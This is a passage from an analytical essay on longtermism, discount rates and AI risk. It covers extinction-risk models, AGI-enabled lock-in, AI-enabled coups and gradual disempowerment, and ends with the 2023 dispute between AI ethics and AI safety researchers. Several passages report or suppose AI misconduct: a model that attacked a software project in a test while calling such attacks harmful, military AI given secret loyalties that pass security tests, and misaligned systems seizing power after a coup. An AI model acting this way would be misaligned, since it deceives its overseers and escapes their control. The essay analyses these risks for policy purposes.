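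Now suppose a government reduces this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. If humanity survives, it gains this century, worth v, plus the expected value of everything afterwards, v(1 − r)/r. Together these come to v/r. The benefit of the policy is therefore

f × r × v/r = f × v

The risk r cancels out. Halving a 20% risk adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 5v, and halving a 2% risk adds one percentage point to the chance of a future worth 50v. Both gains equal 0.5v. Even removing all of this century's risk would add only v, however long humanity could last. If a policy removes a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less the higher we estimate the risk to be. Removing one point is worth 0.5v when the risk is 2% per century but only 0.05v when it is 20%.

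Half a century of life for the whole of humanity is still an enormous benefit, equal to 5 billion lives if v is 10 billion, but it no longer far outweighs every alternative. At a constant risk of 20%, the expected future contains 40 billion lives, 1/2,500 of Greaves and MacAskill's smallest estimate. If AI safety spending reduces the risk by as much as they assume, $100 saves about 0.05 lives. That is twice as many as bednets save, compared with 4,000 times as many under their smallest estimate of future lives. A modest error in the cost estimates could therefore mean that bednets save more.

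*The Paradox of Doom* (2025), a related economics paper, finds that a higher risk of extinction makes a society more impatient, and so less willing to invest in preventing extinction. It uses this to explain why governments neglect such risks, and recommends binding international agreements to counteract it. Thorstad instead concludes that prevention may be less valuable than many pessimists believe.

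The result depends heavily on the assumption that every century is worth the same. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the time elapsed, halving a 20% risk is worth 2.5v. If it grows with the square of the time, halving the risk is worth 22.5v. If it grows with the cube, as it might for a civilisation spreading through space in all directions, halving the risk is worth about 300v. Thorstad doubts that cubic growth is realistic, since demographers expect the population to shrink and expansion into space would have to start soon to make much difference.

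### Whether the danger will pass

Thorstad thinks pessimists would do better to defend the enormous value of prevention by arguing that humanity is living through a "time of perils", a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, risk is high now because people have acquired dangerous technology before learning to manage it, but the risk will fall sharply if they survive.

If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% per century afterwards, the centuries after this one are worth v × 0.999/0.001, or 999v. Surviving this century therefore secures a future worth 1,000v instead of 5v. Halving this century's risk adds 10 percentage points to the chance of survival, which is worth 100v, or 200 times as much as before.

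The table uses Thorstad's formula to show how the value of halving this century's risk depends on how long the 20% risk lasts and how far it then falls.

| Dangerous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 century | 10v | 100v | 1,000v |
| 2 centuries | 8v | 80v | 800v |
| 5 centuries | 4v | 41v | 410v |
| 10 centuries | 1.8v | 14v | 135v |
| 20 centuries | 0.6v | 1.9v | 15v |
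| 50 centuries | 0.5v | 0.5v | 0.5v |

So the danger must end soon, and the risk after that must be very low. If the 20% risk per century lasts for 20 centuries, humanity has only about a 1% chance of reaching safety, and making one of those centuries safer hardly changes that chance.

Thorstad considers three reasons to expect such a fall and finds none strong enough. One is that humanity will become wiser, as Sagan and Ord hope. Thorstad accepts that people may become more patient and cooperative, but sees no explanation of how this would reduce the risk by a factor of hundreds. Better cooperation, for example, might lead governments to consider the whole world's safety instead of only their own country's. For a country with 5% of the world's population, that would make prevention at most 20 times as important to its government.

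Another reason is economic. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who has modelled growth and existential risk, argues that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they will spend more on safety. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the risks that most worry pessimists come from technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a system that can deflect asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, but pessimists complain that societies don't.

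The third reason is that people will settle other planets, so no single disaster could kill everyone. This would help with asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord estimates the total existential risk from natural causes this century at only 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for existential risk overall. A colony on Mars would be little protection against a superintelligence that had already taken over Earth.

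In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside a fourth possibility, that AI itself will end the danger, because it raises too many questions for one paper. This is a large omission, since many people who worry about AI consider it both the greatest risk and the most likely solution. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that humanity may have to survive the arrival of superintelligence only once. If that goes well, a benign superintelligence might remove the other threats. Aligned systems could, for instance, detect new pathogens early or enforce a ban on weapons between countries that do not trust each other. They could also vastly outnumber any misaligned system that appeared later.

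The protection would have to be extremely reliable. If the risk of extinction were 0.1% per century, humanity would survive for an average of about 1,000 centuries, through wars, accidents and inventions that nobody can yet imagine. An AI powerful enough to stop every dangerous project would also be ideal for maintaining a permanent dictatorship. Aligned AI might therefore reduce the risk of extinction while increasing the risk of lock-in.

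But longtermists need only a reasonable chance that the danger will pass. The reply to Thorstad suggests a chance of 5 or 10%. If there is a 5% chance that the risk falls to 0.1% per century after this one, and a 95% chance that it stays at 20%, then halving this century's risk is worth about 5.5v, 11 times as much as in the constant-risk model. If the later risk could fall to 0.01% instead, halving this century's risk is worth about 50v.

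Uncertainty about the hazard rate has a similar effect even without a time of perils. The Stern Review, a British government study of climate economics, used an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, which implies less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the true rate is at least ten times lower. Someone who considers 0.1% and 0.01% equally likely should put the chance of surviving 10,000 years at about 18%. Almost all of that comes from the lower rate, because humanity would very probably be extinct by then at the higher one.

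If AI is what ends the time of perils, alignment is doubly important, because failure would cause a catastrophe and also destroy the protection against later ones. Thorstad (2026) doubts that the danger from AI is so great to begin with. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, he accepts that power would be useful for many goals, but argues that it does not follow that AI systems will pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity. Similarly, money is useful for many goals, but most people wouldn't rob a bank to get it. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and to say whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. The model refused on moral grounds.

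Such answers are weak evidence of how a system will behave. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, although it often called such attacks harmful when asked. Thorstad's broader point is stronger, since attacking a software project is very different from seeking permanent control over humanity.

### How influence fades

Even if humanity survives for a very long time, what people do now may stop making a difference. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, models this by comparing two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes would produce about 10,000 quality-adjusted life years, each equivalent to one year in good health. The alternative is to reduce existential risk, which has an expected value of

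p × ∫ V(t) × e^(−rt) dt

Tarsney's calculation starts 1,000 years from now. Here p is how much the money raises the chance that civilisation still exists then, and V(t) is the value of its existence at each later time t. The last term, e^(−rt), is the chance that nothing has cancelled the effect of the spending by time t. A later catastrophe could destroy the civilisation that the money saved, or another intelligent species might have replaced humanity anyway. Such events happen at a rate of r per year, so r works like a discount rate even though Tarsney assumes no pure time preference.

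If people stay on Earth and V is constant, the integral is roughly V/r. Tarsney sets V at 6 billion life years per year and deliberately sets p very low, at 2 in 100 trillion. With these values, reducing existential risk beats public health only if r is below about 1 in 80 million a year. If civilisation instead spreads through space at a tenth of the speed of light, the number of stars it can use grows with the cube of time, and r only has to be below about 1 in 7,400 a year.

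The later risk in the time-of-perils example, 0.1% per century, is about 1 in 100,000 a year. In Tarsney's model, that is low enough if people settle space, but far too high if they stay on Earth. Thorstad's constant risk of 20% per century, about 1 in 450 a year, is too high in both cases.

But these limits depend heavily on p. Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI imply that $1 million raises the chance of survival by 1 in 100 million, which is 500,000 times Tarsney's value. With that figure, the limit on Earth rises to about 0.6% a year, which even Thorstad's constant risk satisfies. The comparison favors AI, because their figure covers survival for one century and Tarsney's covers a thousand years. Still, people who disagree about what safety money achieves could reach opposite conclusions even if they agree about the horizon.

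Tarsney also considers what happens if r is uncertain. He thinks it would be overconfident to assign less than a 1 in 1,000 chance to people eventually settling space, or less than a 1 in 1,000 chance to r being at most 1 in a million if they do. Those two chances are enough to make reducing existential risk at least 47 times as valuable as public health. He concludes that longtermism still holds despite this challenge, but perhaps over thousands or millions of years instead of billions. At a rate of 1 in 100,000 a year, about 99% of the benefit comes within the first million years, even if people settle space.

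This model also helps to rank risks within AI. Tarsney suggests that preventing extinction may be worth more than reforming institutions or values, because later generations can undo reforms, or would have made them anyway. Suppose that each year there is a 5% chance that a law against biased hiring software is repealed, or that it would have passed that year without today's campaign. The campaign then makes a difference for about 20 years on average. Preventing lock-in would be an exception if the regime were almost impossible to remove.

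### When the discount rate cancels out

The dispute over discounting doesn't affect every long-run comparison. In *Robust Longterm Comparisons* (2024), Ord considers a technology that people either develop now or never develop. With probability s, they survive its development and everyone's well-being is k times as high at every future time. Otherwise, humanity dies out.

Let V be the value of the future without the technology, discounted at any chosen rate. If developing the technology succeeds, which has probability s, the future is worth k × V. If it fails, humanity goes extinct and the future is worth zero. The expected value of developing it is therefore s × k × V, which exceeds V whenever s is greater than 1/k. V cancels from both sides, so the discount rate doesn't affect this threshold. For example, if the technology would make life twice as good, developing it is worth up to a 50%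 risk of extinction, whether the discount rate is 0% or 5%.

This holds only if the technology multiplies well-being by the same factor at all times and leaves population size and the later risk of extinction unchanged. Population and extinction risk can otherwise follow any pattern over time. The discounted total must also be finite, or the totals could not be compared. Bostrom's launch model does not meet these conditions because success in it mostly adds years to the end of people's lives, which is why the discount rate mattered so much in his results.

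Ord's reasoning also applies to some rankings of harms. At any discount rate, a 5% risk of immediate extinction is as bad as a certain, permanent 5% fall in everyone's well-being that begins immediately. If today's AI caused such a fall, economists and longtermists could agree on how to compare it with misalignment. They still could not agree about a harm that lasts only 30 years, or a regime that begins 20 years from now.

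The result also doesn't settle whether to develop AI more slowly. Ord points out that a delay might reduce the risk substantially, and that the discount rate affects how long a delay is worthwhile. The assumption that catastrophe means extinction matters too, because people under a permanent dictatorship would still be alive, and their lives could have some value or be so bad that extinction would be preferable.

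### Small chances of vast value

Suppose a government can either save 1,000 people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves 1,000 times as many lives in expectation, but it will almost certainly fail, and the 1,000 people will die. Philosophers call a theory "fanatical" if it always favours such gambles once the prize is big enough. Greaves and MacAskill consider this one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail.

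They cite a reply by the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, who describe a long series of gambles that starts with a certain benefit. Each gamble has a slightly lower chance of success than the one before, but a vastly larger prize. Anyone who prefers the certain benefit to the last gamble must, at some point in the series, turn down a vastly larger prize because its probability is slightly lower. Avoiding fanaticism therefore also requires a choice that seems unreasonable.

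They also argue that the probabilities are not especially small when a whole society acts. By their estimate, spending $1 billion has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe. People wear bicycle helmets to reduce a risk of about one in a million, roughly the chance of dying on a 35-mile ride. The argument is weaker for individuals, because a $10,000 donation would have only about a one-in-ten-billion chance of preventing a catastrophe.

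Tarsney is more worried about how far a decision can depend on remote possibilities. To test this, he suggests ignoring the best and worst outcomes, up to some small combined probability, and checking whether the ranking of options changes. On pessimistic assumptions, ignoring outcomes with a combined probability of 1 in 10¹⁸ could be enough to put public health ahead of reducing existential risk. On more optimistic assumptions, that probability might have to be as high as 1 in 100 million. He considers both figures very rough, and there is no agreed threshold below which a probability is too small to matter.

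Some philosophers object to adding up the benefits. AI safety spending only very slightly improves the prospects of each person in the far future, and these philosophers doubt that any number of such gains could outweigh saving someone's life today. Greaves and MacAskill answer that people can have a duty to vote or to fight in a just war, even though doing so is very unlikely to affect the outcome for any particular person. They admit that, unlike these examples, funding AI safety instead of bednets might involve leaving identifiable people to die.

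Longtermists could also be wrong about what would help. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to spread Christianity by force and would not have thought of promoting science. Today's longtermists could be making equally bad mistakes. Greaves and MacAskill reply that people can only act on the evidence they have, and that funding more research is itself an option. Their reply is a good reason not to give up, but it also favours measures that are easy to reverse.

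Someone who ignores very small probabilities can still put AI first. In Greaves and MacAskill's calculations, AI safety saves 4,000 times as many lives as bednets even if people never leave Earth or create digital minds. But that figure assumes 10¹⁴ future lives, or about a million years of humanity at 10 billion lives per century. If the risk remains at 20% per century, the chance of surviving even 10,000 years is about 1 in 5 billion, so this more modest case for AI safety still depends on a good chance that the danger will pass.

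## Lock-in: an event that may come soon and matter for very long

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it technically possible to build a regime that nobody could remove. An institution that relied on AGI could pursue almost any set of values for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They leave open how likely anyone is to use AGI this way.

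### How a regime could stop changing

Regimes change partly because their leaders die and cannot control what their successors believe. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for the AI research group Forethought, William MacAskill explains how AGI could remove these limits. He imagines a country, company or alliance that dominates the rest of the world and wants its constitution to last indefinitely.

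The hegemon would first train an AGI to understand the constitution and to pursue its enforcement as a goal. Judges applying a written constitution have to guess what its drafters would have thought about a new case, but the AGI could answer directly. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton instead of asking the Supreme Court.

A computer can make exact copies of an AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Stored data decays, but the hegemon could keep copies in many places, compare them regularly and correct any that differ from the majority. If it keeps 21 copies, and each copy of a given binary digit has a 1% chance of going wrong in a year, the chance that a majority (at least 11) go wrong in the same year is about 1 in 30 quadrillion. With annual corrections, the chance that the digit has changed after a million years is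 still about 1 in 30 billion.

Working AGIs would keep learning, and their goals might drift, so the hegemon could periodically reload the original AGI and have it check its successors. The hegemon could also build every military and police robot to obey the constitution and to look for anyone making machines that don't, so it would no longer need soldiers who might refuse an order.

Citizens might not even want to rebel, and a dictator whose subjects all approve of the regime doesn't need to watch them. MacAskill expects most of the beings people create after AGI to be AI systems whose preferences their makers choose, and he thinks parents may eventually choose some of their children's preferences too.

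Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman estimate that an institution could last for millions of years under certain conditions. Most of the world's economic and military powers would have to agree to set it up and give it the means to defend itself. Its designers would also have to know how to make an AGI pursue the goals they intend, which nobody can yet do reliably.

They also define lock-in broadly, as any moment after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely, even if the regime it produces can still change. If the United States or China came to dominate the world, for example, its government might change enormously over the following centuries, but which country won could still shape everything that came later. Lock-in in this sense can be good, as with a permanent end to slavery.

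### Where the plan could fail

Exact storage is easier to defend than the other steps. But the calculation above assumes that copies fail independently, and a war or a deliberate attack could corrupt most of them together.

The hegemon could specify the wrong values. A constitution has to cover situations that its writers cannot imagine, such as how many votes to give a million copies of one mind. Asking the original AGI shows only whether its successors agree with it, and the original may have misunderstood its makers. AI systems do not always act as they say they would, as the UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos 5 showed. Reading an AGI's goals directly from its weights would solve this problem, but no one can do that yet.

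A mistake of this kind would not necessarily prevent lock-in. An AGI with goals the founders did not intend could use the same copies and robots to protect those goals.

Outside rivals have ended many regimes. In 1979, Vietnam's army removed Cambodia's Khmer Rouge, which had held power for less than four years. MacAskill thinks that if AI rapidly improves itself, even a small lead could give one country or alliance a decisive advantage over the rest. Even without a single winner, each country might lock in its own regime if defending territory stays much easier than attacking it. He accepts that past defensive advantages, such as castles and trenches, were temporary, but thinks the cycle of new weapons defeating old defenses could end once people have invented nearly everything there is to invent. Nobody knows how far off that is, and a regime would have to survive every new weapon until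 then.

Control of space could determine which rivals remain. In November 2026, Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter introduced a podcast episode about whether the United States could lock other countries out of space, since SpaceX may soon give the country about 99% of the world's launch capacity. Rivals could respond with jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers or strikes on launch sites. Avi Parrack, a former Forethought researcher, expects the United States to build the capability to dominate space but refrain from using it.

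A regime can also break up from inside. The members of a ruling alliance may disagree about what their constitution means, and each might have its own AGIs. Replacing soldiers with loyal machines prevents disobedience, but it doesn't stop the rulers from quarrelling. A sole dictator would have no partners to quarrel with, but could change their mind. MacAskill accepts this possibility but thinks it less likely in someone who never has to hear an opposing argument.

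The most familiar objection is that past attempts at lock-in failed. The Nazis predicted a thousand-year Reich, which lasted 12 years. To show how often rulers try to entrench their beliefs, MacAskill cites Mary I, who burned Protestants in 16th-century England and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. Her example also shows how quickly such efforts can collapse, since Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass within a few years. But Elizabeth could reverse the policy only because Mary had died, and AI might remove death as a cause of change, either by extending rulers' lives or by replacing them with copies. A world government also would not face foreign armies like those that destroyed the Nazis. So although history is good evidence that rulers try to make their power permanent, it is weaker evidence that they would keep failing with AGI.

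However, regimes often fall for reasons their founders never considered. If unforeseen flaws had a 1% chance per century of bringing down an AGI-based regime, it would last about 10,000 years on average, far short of the millions of years that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider feasible.

### Length and the consequence horizon

If the chance of undoing a regime is q each year, the regime lasts about 1/q years on average. A 1% chance gives 100 years, and a one-in-a-million chance gives a million years. The table shows how many of those years a planner counts on average if the consequence horizon starts when the regime does.

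| Yearly chance of undoing it | Expected length | 10-year horizon | 100-year horizon | No cut-off, 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 years | 6.5 | 10 | 7.9 |
| 1% | 100 years | 9.6 | 63 | 26 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 10 | 95 | 33 |
| 1 in a million | 1 million years | 10 | 100 | 34 |

A ten-year consequence horizon leaves out about 90% of the harm from a regime that lasts a century on average, and 99.999% of the harm from one that lasts a million years. It also makes the two look almost equally bad, because it counts 9.6 expected years of the first and 10 of the second. Discounting at 3% has a similar effect. The million-year regime lasts 10,000 times as long as the hundred-year one but counts for only a third more.

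Suppose a planner considers every event that might begin in the next ten years. That would include a lasting dictatorship that begins in year eight. But if the planner also stops counting harm after year ten, only two years of the dictatorship are counted, the same as for a junta that takes power in year eight and falls in year ten.

The importance of extinction depends less on the consequence horizon because extinction kills everyone at once. Even a planner who counts only one year of consequences would count eight billion deaths. A dictatorship that kills few people may do only moderate harm in any one year, so almost all of its importance comes from how long it lasts.

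Nobody knows q, and the regime's average length depends mostly on the lowest plausible values of q. Suppose someone is 99.9% sure that q is 1% but gives a 1-in-1,000 chance that it is one in a million. They should expect the regime to last about 1,100 years on average, 11 times as long as if they were certain of 1%. The increase comes from a possibility they consider very unlikely, so anyone who distrusts arguments from tiny probabilities has reason to distrust this average.

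The chance of undoing a regime may also fall as its rulers consolidate their power. MacAskill describes leaders who can initially secure power for only 10 years, but use that time to secure another 20, and then another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the periods keep doubling and the leaders have a 90% chance of holding power through each one, their chance of lasting seven periods, or 1,270 years, is 0.9⁷, about 48%. If they instead had a 10% risk of losing power every decade, their chance of lasting that long would be about 1 in 650,000.

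The result depends on each stage being no riskier than the last, despite being twice as long. Past rulers also used their time in power to extend it, and most eventually failed. MacAskill thinks AGI would change the odds, and that a group in power today might be able to hold on until the technology for permanent rule arrives. If so, the decisive event could happen within a short occurrence window even if AGI does not.

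### A coup that needs few people

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines the fastest route to lock-in, a small group seizing power. Plotters have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. In future, political or military leaders could replace those people with AI systems that obey only the leaders. The head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into military systems, which would pass security tests and later act against the government. Or a few insiders could have sole access to superhuman abilities in cyberattack, weapons design and strategy.

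All three methods require AI that outperforms human experts at the relevant work, so their timing depends on when such AI arrives. MacAskill cites the forecasting site Metaculus, which in 2025 gave a 77% chance that AGI, on one definition, would arrive by 2045. If the AI Futures Project's forecasts of November 2026 are right, such a coup could become possible within a few years.

Political opponents, journalists and officials who might resist would probably suffer first, so even a planner with a ten-year consequence horizon would count serious harm. The new regime might not last, since many coups fail within days and many dictators fall within a few years. To achieve lock-in, the plotters would also have to remove the usual ways of losing power.

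A reader of the report commented that anyone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it and cannot easily have people control it, so a coup attempt would also make it much easier for misaligned systems to take power for themselves. The values locked in for centuries might then be the AI's rather than those of the rulers who used it.

### Losing influence without a coup

Lock-in could also happen more slowly, without anyone seizing power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that companies and governments could replace people with AI one task at a time because it is cheaper or better, until people have no real influence. Institutions serve people partly because people vote and spend money, but also because institutions need their work. In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60% of GDP for over a century. A government that depends on workers'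 taxes and soldiers' loyalty has good reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content.

If most tax revenue came from AI, governments would have less reason to respond to their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with rentier states, which live on sources such as oil and can neglect their citizens more easily. AI could also help a government predict protests and stop them before they start. Elections might continue, but politicians could come to rely on AI to write the laws and even to explain them.

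State support for everyone who has lost their wages can make the problem worse, because citizens then depend on the state while the state no longer depends on them. *Position* (2026) proposes a tax on AI and urges governments to adopt it before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. The tax could pay for that support, but it would also make governments dependent on AI revenue, which is what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Norway offers some reassurance because it has remained a democracy despite huge oil revenues, although it was already one when it found the oil.

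Kulveit and colleagues give no date of their own but quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 saw a 50% chance that people would gradually give up control to AGI in a way that leads to extinction. He placed four-fifths of that chance between 2030 and 2040. Workers would be among the first to suffer, as their wages fell. A planner with a short horizon might classify this as ordinary job loss, or even as a success, because the economy could be growing rapidly while people lost influence over it.

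*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that lock-in could begin before AI works alone. Teams of people with AI assistants may outcompete people without them, even if the assistants make the teams' work reflect human values less well.

Growing dependence on AI is not enough to show lock-in. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing both meaningful influence and, permanently, any realistic way to restore it. People might lose influence long before they lose the means to regain it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how the first loss could lead to the second. On this account, public outrage about selected issues makes human deliberation look inefficient, so institutions delegate more decisions to AI. People then lose the skills they would need to challenge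 those decisions, and eventually cannot take them back. Short-sighted politics would therefore help cause lock-in as well as make it easy to overlook. The last step in this account is the weakest, because people can relearn lost skills if they have enough time and a strong enough reason.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, disputes that everyone would lose power. Wages might disappear, but people would still own the companies and computers, so income would flow to them. Aligned AI could also warn its owners when they were about to lose control. The reply therefore concludes that power would probably end up with a small number of owners and officials. It estimates that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

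Ownership may not protect people as well as this assumes. English aristocrats owned most of the land before the Industrial Revolution, yet most of them missed out on the new industrial wealth. The great majority of people, who own little, would still lose political influence if a few owners ruled.

The reply also suggests leaving most work on this risk until later, since people will have time to understand a slow process and better AI to help them respond. That is a good argument if people can still act once the harm is obvious. Coups leave much less time, so preventing them is more urgent.

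Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios depict society sliding towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He expects people to organise for or against AI before the most advanced systems exist. Their expectations alone could change events, much as customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Such resistance would make a smooth loss of influence less likely, but it might not reduce the chance of lock-in, because a frightened government could respond to unrest with more surveillance.

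### Values fixed early in a successful transition

Lock-in could also follow a transition to advanced AI that seems to go well. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) separates the chance that humanity survives from how good the future is if it does. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, but its future would then be only a tenth as good as the best one people could achieve. Removing every threat to survival would raise the expected value from 8% of the maximum to 10%. Making that future as good as possible, with the same chance of survival, would raise it from 8% to 80%.

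In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill describes how early choices could keep the future at that lower level. People might alter their own minds so that no evidence could shake their faith in a religion or a political party. The first groups to settle other star systems might keep them forever, if such systems are easy to defend. Or a country could have AGI enforce its present moral views. A government able to do this in 1800 might have made slavery permanent.

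MacAskill expects these choices to follow AGI within years or decades. He estimates that the variance in the value of the future, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover. The first victims are hard to identify, because people alive at the time may well approve of the values they are fixing. Most of the harm would fall on later generations, so a planner who counts only people alive today would give this route very little weight.

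MacAskill also questions whether extinction deserves its special place among long-term risks, since another civilisation might replace ours. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. If none did, he sees about a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. If these replacements were as good as human civilisation, preventing extinction would be worth perhaps 75% less to the far future than it first appears. These are guesses about events that may be hundreds of millions of years away. The most obvious reason to prevent extinction, that it would kill everyone alive, doesn't depend on them.

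His practical advice is much less developed. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), he says that nobody has examined his proposed actions in depth. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* finds his arguments surprisingly robust, but warns that many of the proposals may have no effect. Forethought's *William MacAskill* page lists follow-up essays from January 2026 on world government and on a global convention to govern rapid AI progress.

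Anyone who tries to secure good values for the distant future is also attempting a form of lock-in, and may be wrong about which values are good. Keeping options open also carries risk, even if it seems safer. MacAskill observes that a democrat who refuses to entrench democracy leaves open the possibility of a later fascist government.

### Surveillance and concentrated power today

People who look only ten years ahead still have a reason to care about lock-in, because it would harm people long before anyone knew whether it was permanent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 1% chance that a global regime takes power soon and reduces the well-being of eight billion people by a tenth. Over the regime's first ten years, the expected loss is equivalent to 80 million years of life, or two million people each dying 40 years early.

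Many of the precautions also address present concerns. *Here Are The Pathways* recommends limiting surveillance to prevent a permanent dictatorship, and auditing AI systems for secret loyalties. Privacy campaigners also want to limit surveillance, for the sake of people alive now. The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho considers competition policy a critical tool for preventing AI from creating unprecedented inequality. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to remain a normal technology, also count mass surveillance and concentrated power among its main dangers.

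The horizon still affects how much people should sacrifice to avoid these dangers. A surveillance network might stop terrorists from releasing an engineered virus, and MacAskill thinks such benefits will give governments a strong incentive to build these networks. A planner with a ten-year horizon would weigh the lives the network saves against the loss of privacy and the risk of abuse in that decade. A planner who counts the next 100,000 years would worry much more about whether anyone could later dismantle the network. Even a 1-in-1,000 chance that it sustains a dictatorship for all 100,000 years amounts to an expected 100 years of dictatorship. The second planner might reject a network that the first would accept, but both could support an expiry date and human operators who can refuse an order.

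## The quarrel between AI ethics and AI safety researchers

AI ethics and AI safety researchers both want to limit the harm AI does. Ethics researchers mostly study systems already in use, asking for example whether a hiring program discriminates and who is responsible if it does. Safety researchers mostly study how to keep capable systems reliable and under human control, and many of them worry that AI could cause human extinction. In spring 2023 the two communities quarrelled in public, and much of the disagreement was about time horizons. Ethics researchers accused safety researchers of neglecting people whom AI was already hurting. Safety researchers replied that it was not too early to prepare for worse harms.

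The time horizon explains part of this split. But the documents and later studies suggest that disagreements about evidence, probability and the trustworthiness of AI companies matter at least as much.

### The letters of 2023

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. By early May it had 27,565 signatures. The letter asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda and automate all jobs. It also asked whether they should develop nonhuman minds that might "eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", but did not say when this might happen.

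The first source the letter cited was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru, Bender and colleagues, who wrote that paper, responded within days in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023). They objected that the letter dwelt on hypothetical risks and ignored "the actual harms resulting from the deployment of AI systems today". The harms they listed were worker exploitation and data theft, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They attributed the letter's focus to longtermism, which they called a dangerous ideology.

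Their claim that the letter addressed none of these harms goes too far. It included a question about propaganda, a demand for watermarks on synthetic media, and an objection to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". Gebru and colleagues endorsed the last two points. But they were right that the letter didn't mention the workers who filter disturbing material for AI companies, or the artists whose work the companies had taken. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, one of the four, Margaret Mitchell, called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have".

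The Future of Life Institute responded on the same day that the Stochastic Parrots authors published their statement. Its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) described discrimination, misinformation and other present harms as deeply concerning, and pointed to the institute's support for the European Union's AI Act. It said present and future risks were "not mutually exclusive challenges". It also explained that the institute assumed AGI was possible and would come "sooner than many expected". This argument relies on AGI arriving soon and does not require giving any weight to distant generations.

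In May 2023, after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton warned about the technology, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) of the Oxford Internet Institute replied that the risks were "real and here now, not in a science fiction future". Two weeks later, the Center for AI Safety published the best-known document of the dispute, the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. It says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...". Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

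The sentence specifies no time horizon, so both someone who expected a catastrophe within ten years and a longtermist thinking about the next million years could sign it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) added that it was crucial to address the harms people were already suffering. It quoted the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, as saying it was "not too early" to put guardrails in place against future harms.

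### The argument from urgency

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan made the most explicit argument about timing in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published the day the statement appeared. Narayanan, a computer scientist, later co-wrote "AI as Normal Technology".

They argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. If the signatories believed that current systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them should shut down their data centres at once. Since those company heads had not done so, most signatories presumably thought that runaway AI was "a way off yet" and would require a scientific advance nobody could predict. They concluded that society should give more weight to harms it could already reduce, such as growing inequality and the loss of freedom to powerful governments and companies.

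The argument has two weak points. First, a company head who fears catastrophe might still carry on, expecting rivals to continue if one company stopped. The Future of Life Institute had made this point in its answers two months earlier. Second, a distant danger can still be urgent if preparing for it takes a long time. A government that needs 15 years to build an effective international regulator has to start now to be ready for a system that arrives in 15 years.

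Lazar and colleagues also gave reasons that have little to do with timing. They expected people using AI recklessly or maliciously to cause disasters well before any AI system did so by itself. They also distrusted company leaders who wanted to profit from the technology while advising governments on how to regulate it. Both objections still apply even if superhuman AI is only a few years away, and the second arguably becomes more pressing.

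The title of Nature's editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* puts the argument entirely in terms of time. The editorial complained mainly that talk of all-powerful machines encourages countries to race each other, which benefits technology companies, and that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. A later article on how the public assesses risk, *Big bang, low bar* (2024), criticises those who want to push existential risk aside "or into the distant future".

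### Researchers who reject the two camps

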